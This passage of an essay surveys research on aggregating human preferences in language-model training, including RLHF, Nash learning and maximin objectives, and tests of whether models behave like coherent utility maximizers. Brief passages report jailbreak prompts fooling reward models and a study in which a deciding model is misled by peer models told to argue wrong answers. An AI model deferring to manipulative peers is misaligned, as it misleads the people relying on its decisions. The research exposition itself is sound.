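| Option B | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.475 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Trained policy | 0.467 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

The toss scores higher than either of its results. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) splits the penalty into two parts. The first is linear and gives each answer a fixed bonus, β log π₀(y), for being likely under the starting model. The second is β times the entropy of π, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Entropy is zero for any sure answer and positive for any mixture, so the second part alone causes the violation.

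But the same trained model can come from an objective that obeys the axiom. Gölz and colleagues prove that a penalty is equivalent to a fixed limit on the divergence. In the example, a trainer who maximizes expected reward alone, but may not let the divergence exceed 0.21, gets the same 57%, 35% and 8%. Choosing A for certain would exceed that limit, with a divergence of 1.10. Whether this kind of training violates independence therefore depends on whether we treat closeness to the starting model as something the trainer values or as a limit on what the trainer may choose.

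In practice, the penalty usually preserves little randomness. Slocum and colleagues consider two answers, where a share p of people prefer the first. If the starting model is neutral, the trained model's odds of giving the first answer are

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

| Share who prefer the first answer | Model gives it at β = 1 | Model gives it at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
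| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so an answer preferred by even a modest majority can get nearly all of the probability. They propose giving entropy its own weight, α, separate from the weight on staying close to the starting model. When α = 1 and the starting model is neutral, each answer's probability matches its share of support. They got the best results at intermediate values of α, because text quality drops when α is too high.

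Amplifying the majority corrects mistakes when raters would agree after a second look, but it overrides the minority's preference when they want different things. In the public dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this is random error. Pooled comparisons don't show which disagreements are errors and which are real differences in preference.

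### Copying a random labeler

At β = 1, the model in the table behaves like the random ballot that Ngo suggested for disagreements about values. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove a more general version in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, and that the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities from the Bradley–Terry fit. Pooled RLHF then gives each person the same expected welfare as picking a random labeler for each question and copying that labeler's choice.

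With two answers, the fitting step is a form of the product rule. Suppose 55% of people choose A and 45% choose B. A model that gives A probability q fits the data best when it maximizes

0.55 log q + 0.45 log(1 − q).

This is the logarithm of q^0.55 × (1 − q)^0.45, which is Garrabrant's weighted product if each person's utility is 1 for their favorite and 0 otherwise. It peaks at q = 0.55. As a ranking of lotteries, it violates independence, but its purpose is to predict people's choices accurately, and when people are divided, an accurate forecast has to give both options some probability.

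A utilitarian would instead give the answer with the higher total utility every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much welfare a random labeler loses by comparison, using people's real choices in four areas. They counted welfare as the gain over choosing between the answers at random:

| Decisions | Welfare lost |
|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which language model answer is better | 26.0% |
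| Who gets donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% |

These figures weight all labelers equally and assume that they always choose what they prefer. Losses were larger where majorities were narrower. In theory the loss can get arbitrarily close to 100%, because a small group may have a great deal at stake on a question that most people barely care about.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also explain why the standard fit doesn't find the utilitarian answer by itself. Giving slightly more weight to one person's choice on one question might raise or lower total welfare. If developers had set the weights to maximize welfare, no such change could raise it. The standard fit guarantees only that these effects average to zero over the whole training set, so large individual gains and losses can remain.

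When a model copies a random labeler, nobody can gain by lying, provided that people report only which answer they prefer and the model follows each labeler with a fixed probability. The random ballot shares this advantage over the Borda count and the utilitarian rule.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF. It alternates between assigning users to groups and fitting a reward model to each group's comparisons, then applies maximin across the groups. The same year, Huiying Zhong and colleagues proposed a multi-party training method that lets the designer choose a utilitarian, Nash or leximin objective.

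These methods apply the fair rules directly, and a language model can carry out the resulting lottery by sampling its answers. If the learned rewards matched Ann's and Ben's utilities and there were no penalty, each objective would give the same result as the corresponding rule. The utilitarian objective is linear in the probabilities and would select A, while the Nash and maximin objectives are nonlinear and would select lotteries between A and B.

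Training usually covers many prompts, so a group's expected reward can be an average over all of them. The model can then favor Ann on some prompts and Ben on others, much as when they bargained once over a whole policy. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if the designer of such a policy maximizes total welfare but guarantees everyone a minimum, the best policy maximizes a weighted sum that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Maximin is the special case in which the designer sets the minimum as high as possible.

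Researchers tested guaranteed minimum levels of welfare on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model answers. Pooled RLHF, maximizing total welfare, and copying a random labeler each left some people worse off than random choices would have. Guaranteed minimums protected these people but lowered average welfare, and most of the loss came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate.

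Maximin over groups also depends on finding the right groups. When Aouad and colleagues tried Chakraborty's grouping algorithm on their simulated personas, using two groups gave a better estimate of average utility than standard RLHF, but using three or five groups did worse than using two. The sign estimator did better than all of them without information about which comparisons came from the same person. This experiment tested the grouping step and did not test whether maximin treats the groups fairly.

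Developers can avoid part of the problem when users don't need to share a result. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort users into a few groups with similar preferences and train a separate robot controller for each group. In simulated walking and running tasks, the separate controllers did better than a single shared one on all three of the paper's measures of social welfare. This method would suit Ann and Ben if each were choosing how their own powered leg brace should move, but not if they had to share one prize.

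Developers also combine reward models because any one model may be wrong. Kim and colleagues average three reward models within each group. An average gives every answer a fixed score, so the objective stays linear. A more cautious developer could score each answer by the lowest of the three rewards. That objective is also linear, but it would select C if the three models disagreed as Ann and Ben do. If the developer instead calculated each model's expected reward over the whole policy and took the lowest, the objective would be curved and could favor a lottery, as maximin does. The lottery would hedge against errors in the reward models, so it would be useful even if nobody had a claim to a fair chance.

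Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a method that comes close to judging each answer by its worst case. They trained a model on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model predicted a range of possible scores for each answer, and they used the first percentile of that range as the answer's score. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. With first-percentile scores, this fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. An answer that is excellent by one of these standards and terrible by the other is a bad answer, but it's less clear that a coin toss is bad because one person will lose it.

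### Nash learning and cycling majorities

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use a reward model. It is named after Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The players are two copies of the language model, not two users, and each copy's strategy is a policy chosen to produce answers that people prefer to the other copy's. Unlike Nash bargaining, the method uses no disagreement point and does not multiply utilities.

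Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, explain that it wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. To see when it randomizes, suppose three equal groups rank three answers as follows:

- Group 1 prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- Group 2 prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- Group 3 prefers Z to X and X to Y.

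If two-thirds of people prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X, a model that always gives the same answer loses by a margin of one-third to a model that always gives one of the others. A model that gives each answer a third of the time has an average margin of zero against any opponent. The method scores a policy by its margin against its strongest opponent, so it ranks this lottery above X, Y and Z, which violates independence.

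If there is no cycle, the majority can still get its first choice for certain. When 55% of users agree with Ann and 45% with Ben, A beats both B and C, so the maximal lottery is A for certain. If the users split evenly, every pair of options ties and any lottery is an equilibrium, including C for certain. The method can choose C even though everyone would prefer a coin toss between A and B, because it has no data on how much anyone likes C.

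Nash learning has a better worst case than RLHF. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible guarantee, which in the earlier example with sharp choices is about 40% of the highest average utility. They can guarantee only about 16% for RLHF when there is no limit on how far the trained model can move from the starting model. With such a limit, RLHF's worst case gets exponentially worse as people's choices become sharper.

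The limit can make the model give a worse answer when the comparisons include answers that it rarely gives. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular answer, c, that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model then fits those comparisons even if that makes it less accurate on the rare ones between a and b. The limit prevents the trained model from switching to c, so if the reward model ranks a and b in the wrong order, the trained model gives the worse of the two answers it can produce. Nash learning avoids this because it compares policies only with others that satisfy the same limit.

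Cai and Zheng propose showing each user several answers and letting them choose. They measure how often a user prefers at least one of k answers to a rival model's single answer, and prove that the best rate anyone can guarantee is k/(k + 1), or two-thirds for two answers and 90% for nine. Drawing several answers from a model trained by ordinary Nash learning can't guarantee much more than 50%, since the model may give the majority's favorite every time. So they train with k + 1 players instead of two, which rewards variety. Like Kim's separate controllers, this helps when Ann and Ben can each take a different answer.

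### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Aggregation begins before anyone fits a model, because human feedback is expensive and developers must decide whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human labels for 20% of comparisons and uses an AI's guesses for the rest. They define each person's utility, Uᵢ, as how accurately the resulting labels represent that person's preferences. Their method then chooses comparisons to maximize

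Σ wᵢ(Uᵢ + ε)^ρ/ρ,

where wᵢ is the person's weight and ε is a small constant. This is the family of rules that runs from the sum, at ρ = 1, through the product, at ρ = 0, toward maximin. Here it applies to the attention people get from the developer, instead of to the answers they get from the model.

With extra weight for a target group and ρ = −5, the method recovered 75–86% of the average benefit of using correct labels for every comparison. Choosing informative comparisons mattered much more than the fairness rule. With equal weights, moving from the sum to ρ = −5 improved label accuracy for the worst-represented tenth of people by at most 0.29 percentage points. Doubling the target group's weight improved its accuracy by 9 to 10 points. After training, however, four combinations of weights and ρ differed by at most 0.13 points on any measure for the people whose labels were in the training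 data. The method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points in the same tests. The people were simulated and the language model was small, so results might differ for larger systems with real users.

### What leading laboratories do

Siththaranjan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that developers had trained GPT-4 and Claude with RLHF, which fits a reward model to human feedback and then optimizes for its scores. In 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues still described RLHF as the standard approach for frontier models. This supports treating pooled comparisons as a realistic case, but it doesn't establish how the leading laboratories now combine them. Neither paper reports how those companies weigh different groups, how strong a penalty they use, or whether any released model was trained with a maximin or Nash objective.

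The details of training could completely change which answers a model gives. A model trained on averaged rewards with a weak penalty will mostly give the majority's answer, while one trained for proportional variety will not. A company also weights people's preferences when it recruits labelers, even if it never writes the weights down. If it hires nine people who think like Ann for every one who thinks like Ben, a model that copies a random labeler will side with Ann 90% of the time, whatever the balance among its users.

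## Whether language models behave like one agent or several

A model's choices may follow a different rule from the one its developers trained it with, or no rule at all. Researchers therefore ask trained models to choose between options thousands of times and check the answers against the axioms. If a model behaves like a single expected utility maximizer, its choices should fit one ranking, and it should value a lottery at the probability-weighted average value of the possible results. If it behaves like a group of sub-agents, its choices may form cycles, or it may prefer a lottery to every one of its results. Most experiments so far have looked for cycles.

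### Evidence for a single utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, repeated this for many pairs, and fitted utilities to the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome x varies from one question to the next around an average μ(x), with standard deviation s(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

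Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

These utilities fit the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, which is good evidence of transitivity. The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured how confidently a model chose, but they accepted only A or B as an answer, so the model had no way to indicate that it couldn't compare two outcomes.

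They also presented lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The gap was smaller in larger models, including when a model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. Expected utility theory implies independence, so this is indirect evidence that the models satisfy the axiom. But the average gap can be small even if a model violates independence by valuing a few lotteries above both of their outcomes.

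In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four axioms separately. For independence, they asked a model to choose between two options, then mixed both with the same third option and asked again. For example, a model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when both lotteries otherwise pay $10. For continuity, they offered a choice between $20 and a lottery that paid either $30 or $10, raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points, and checked whether the model switched only once. Models that reason in writing before they answer complied with the axioms more often than models that answer immediately.

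This is less informative about independence than it seems. The prompt for the continuity and independence questions included the instruction "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain." A model that follows this instruction satisfies independence whatever it would otherwise prefer. The example is also easy. One lottery offers a bigger prize at the same odds, so even someone who shows the Allais pattern would pass. A harder question would offer a bigger prize at worse odds, as Allais did.

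Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to maximize expected money even without being told to, so the instruction to do so may not have changed much. But all of this money goes to one recipient. A model could satisfy independence whenever it gambles for one person and still choose to toss a coin to decide which of two people benefits.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the usual pattern of answers to Allais's questions doesn't show which axiom has failed. The person may violate independence or, on an analysis by the philosopher Isaac Levi, may satisfy independence but lack a complete ranking. A group that ranks options only when its members are unanimous also satisfies independence but lacks a complete ranking, so an experimenter who sees only its choices could wrongly conclude that it violates independence.

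### Irrelevant alternatives

Language models violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives more often than they violate transitivity. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation, answering with a single letter. The models did almost perfectly on transitivity, continuity, and preferring investments with a higher return or lower risk. They did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives and on reflexivity, which here means giving an option the same value wherever it appears in the list.

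Buchanan and Foster use a version of the condition for choices that involve chance. If a model picks investment X twice as often as Y, it should still do so after the experimenter adds a third investment, Z. They found that adding an investment clearly worse than another could change that ratio. The order of preference usually stayed the same, so these models would mostly satisfy Nash's version, which concerns only what gets chosen. But when two options are nearly tied, as they are for Ann and Ben, a useless extra option could decide who gets the prize.

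Buchanan and Foster tested six conditions, but the independence axiom was not among them. Every model they tested was averse to risk, unlike the reasoning models that Tak and colleagues studied, perhaps because the models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't work through the calculation first. Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model to have whatever degree of risk aversion they chose, and its choices matched the target closely. A developer can therefore set a model's attitude to risk.

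### Do the utilities affect anything else?

A utility function that fits a model's answers to survey questions may have little to do with the rest of its behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so a single ranking described the choices well. Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

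Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared the results:

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome ranked high, or ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could do better work when asked, and a harmful outcome made their work worse, so they weren't ignoring the sponsor. But their own rankings had no detectable effect on the quality of their work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. This counts against treating the fitted utilities as goals that a model pursues in everything it does.

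Mazeika and colleagues asked language models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, without listing the options. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so their rankings had some influence on what they chose.

Choices between lotteries seem to carry over less well. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, studied 54 models and 547 people using standard surveys about taking risks, choices such as $8 for sure or a 50% chance of $20, and real dilemmas that people had written, for example about retraining for a new career. A model's survey answers predicted how risky its advice on the dilemmas would be, and a person's survey answers predicted which advice they preferred, but lottery choices predicted neither. Although Fish and colleagues measured attitudes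 to risk and didn't test an axiom, their result is a reason to doubt that a model that satisfies independence in questions about dollar amounts will also satisfy it when advising two people with competing claims.

### Evidence for several rankings

Cycles may be rare in the largest models, but random error doesn't easily explain the inconsistencies in smaller ones. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks of 50 items each: which joke is funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They asked about every pair of items repeatedly, with four wordings and in both orders.

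They tested strong stochastic transitivity. This condition applies when a model picks X over Y at least half the time and Y over Z at least half the time. It requires the model to pick X over Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, a model that picks X over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time should pick X over Z at least 70% of the time. If it does so only 65% of the time, it violates the condition, although its choices contain no cycle.

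Sampling error alone produces some violations. To measure this effect, Chawla and colleagues scored each item by how often the model picked it, fitted a curve that turned differences in score into choice probabilities, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from that curve. The real violations were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, even when the wording and order were fixed. Some violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

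Cycles like this are better evidence against a single ranking than the milder violations. The condition follows from a single ranking only if random error affects every item equally, but in Mazeika's statistical model some outcomes can have noisier utilities than others. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.1, with standard deviations of 1, 0 and 1. The formula then gives probabilities of 84% for X over Y, 54% for Y over Z, and 78% for X over Z. The probability for X over Z is below the 84% that the condition requires, although there is only one ranking. Unequal noise can't produce a cycle, because the item with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

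### Counting the rankings

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers combine several rankings, each consistent by itself. If a model follows a different ranking each time it answers, its combined answers can form a cycle, just as majority votes can. The probability of picking item i over item j is then

Σₖ πₖ[αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)].

Here πₖ is the probability of using ranking k, and θᵢₖ is item i's score in that ranking. The model guesses at random with probability αₖ and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

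To summarize the weights, they calculate an effective number of rankings,

exp(−Σₖ πₖ log πₖ).

This is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally. A split of 90% and 10% gives 1.38.

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97 |
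| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(In four of these fits, the estimation procedure worked poorly: DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo on jokes, Qwen 2.5 on moral dilemmas, and Qwen 3.6 on half-lives.)

Predictions of a language model's choices on new pairs were usually at least as accurate when several rankings were allowed as when only one was. The improvement was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

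The exact numbers are less certain. Chawla and colleagues allowed at most five rankings, so DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the maximum. In tests on artificial data, their method worked well with up to four rankings but became less reliable with five. DeepSeek-R1's result is therefore better evidence that one ranking is too few than that there are about five.

Multiple rankings also don't necessarily reflect multiple sets of values. It took nearly five rankings to account for OLMo's answers about city populations, which are a matter of fact. Chawla and colleagues attribute such results to confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1, for example, put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. They interpret the moral results as coherent but distinct systems of value, although the calculation is the same for both.

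Multiple rankings also can't explain all of the inconsistency. On moral dilemmas, describing Gemma 4 31B's answers took only one ranking, while describing GPT-OSS 20B's took nearly four. Yet with the wording and order fixed, Gemma violated strong stochastic transitivity by slightly more than GPT-OSS did. Something other than a mixture of rankings, perhaps unequal noise, must explain Gemma's violations.

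Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish multiple rankings from errors correlated across items. They also have no independent evidence that the rankings exist, from the models' written reasoning or internal activity, for example. They say only that the models behave as if they had several rankings. This limit is sensible because Lee and colleagues showed that one can split a language model's output distribution into parts in endlessly many ways.

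Describing the human answers to the moral dilemmas also took more than one ranking. The most common, with 59% of the weight, prioritized protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, prioritized doctors, executives and other high-status people. Gemma 4's single ranking resembled the first of these and gave no weight to the second. Training that amplifies the majority could produce this result, though the experiment didn't trace where the ranking came from.

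None of this shows that a model prefers lotteries. Chawla and colleagues tested transitivity using only sure outcomes. If a model sacrifices the athlete on half of its runs and the executive on the other half, it may be switching between rankings or indifferent between the two outcomes. Neither explanation implies that it prefers a coin toss between them to getting either one for certain.

### When several models decide together

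Developers can also build a group explicitly, by having several models discuss a decision. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate how acceptable it was to cause harm for a greater good. Each model answered alone, and copies of it answered after discussing the dilemma in groups of two or three for up to six rounds. In personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, the odds of a more accepting rating were about 80% higher in groups. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that would kill one person to save several. Gemma 3's ratings changed most, and GPT-4.1's changed significantly only in groups of three.

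The rules for combining fixed preferences don't predict such a shift. If the members of a group start with the same view, a weighted sum, a product, maximin and a unanimity rule all return that view. The copies started with roughly the same view and ended up with a different one, so the discussion changed their preferences. Harsanyi's theorem could still describe how the group combines its members' final preferences, but testing the members separately wouldn't reveal those preferences.

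"Utilitarian" in the title means accepting harm for a greater good, not adding up anyone's utilities. Human groups show a similar shift because they pay more attention to consequences. In the language models, Keshmirian and colleagues found either less sensitivity to moral norms or more impartiality between strangers and familiar people, depending on the model.

In a different arrangement, one model makes the final decision after hearing from others. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a deciding model the opinions of five peers on questions with known answers, and instructed some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most deciding models coped with one or two such peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three, which made a majority. With all five arguing for the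 wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. More capable peers and longer arguments also misled the deciding model more.

Following a majority is a poor way to combine the interests of several principals, though it is often reasonable when the question is factual and the peers are honest. If Ann's and Ben's agents both reported to a deciding model that behaved like this, Ann could gain influence by sending three agents or by having hers write more. Her weight would then depend on how she presented her case, which is similar to the problem of people exaggerating their utilities. Ko and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't test any of the axioms.

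### Would a model choose the coin toss?

Two experiments on donated kidneys come closest to Diamond's example. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) described two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, and asked who should receive the only kidney. When flipping a coin was an option, people chose it fairly often across the cases, but language models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did.

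Dickerson and colleagues then trained four small models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were to flip a coin. The models began to choose coin flips too, but more than 60% of these came in cases where the person had picked a patient.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found nearly the opposite. In its scenarios, two patients needed a kidney, and one had a habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. Twelve models could give the kidney to either patient or decide at random. They mostly decided at random, whereas most people chose the patient without the habit. Seven of the models were tested both with and without extended reasoning, which, if anything, made random choices more common.

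The models may consider age a fair reason to favor someone but not think patients should lose a kidney because of past behavior, in which case the patients in the later experiment would have equal claims, as in Diamond's example. But some pairs in the earlier experiment differed only in drinking, and the models generally favored the lighter drinker. The change may therefore come from newer models, or from the wording of the later scenarios, which emphasized that one patient lost the kidney because of a bad habit.

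Even a model that always picks the random option may not strictly prefer it, because an expected utility maximizer that is indifferent between the patients can choose any of the three answers. A model might also pick the random option to avoid passing judgment on anyone.

To settle this, researchers could give a model two named principals with equal claims to one prize and let it choose A, B or a coin toss between them. None of the experiments above does this. The experimenter should toss the coin, since models randomize poorly on their own. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models played a game that rewards unpredictability. Without a randomizing tool, they nearly always made the same choice, and usually did so even when told what probabilities to use. With a tool, they followed those probabilities closely.

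The experimenter should also improve A slightly, for example by adding a free drink to Ann's prize. This breaks any tie between A and B. The model should sometimes start with one option and get an offer to switch, because its answers would then distinguish a strict preference for the toss from an incomplete ranking:

| How the model decides | Free choice | Has improved A, offered the toss | Has the toss, offered improved A |
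|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | Improved A | Keeps A | Switches to A |
| Product rule | Toss | Switches to the toss | Keeps the toss |
| Each principal has a veto | Any of the three | Keeps A | Keeps the toss |
| Follows Ann's or Ben's ranking at random | A or B, half the time each | Switches half the time | Switches half the time |

The last row describes a model with several rankings of the kind Chawla and colleagues propose. Its answers would be random, but it would never freely choose the toss, because Ann's ranking puts A first and Ben's puts B first.

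The researchers would need to repeat each question with the names and the order of the options swapped. They should also ask the model to choose between two equally good vacations for Ann alone. If it chooses a coin toss there too, fairness between people can't explain that choice. Hiding the choice inside ordinary work, such as deciding which of two colleagues gets the last seat on a flight, would also help, given what Fish and colleagues found about lottery questions.

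A model that adds up utilities might still choose the toss if it treats losing as easier to bear after a fair chance. The experimenter could check by having Ann and Ben say that they care only about who gets the prize. If the model then stops choosing the toss, it was probably acting on preferences it had wrongly attributed to them. If it still chooses the toss, it is giving weight to fair chances even though neither of them does.
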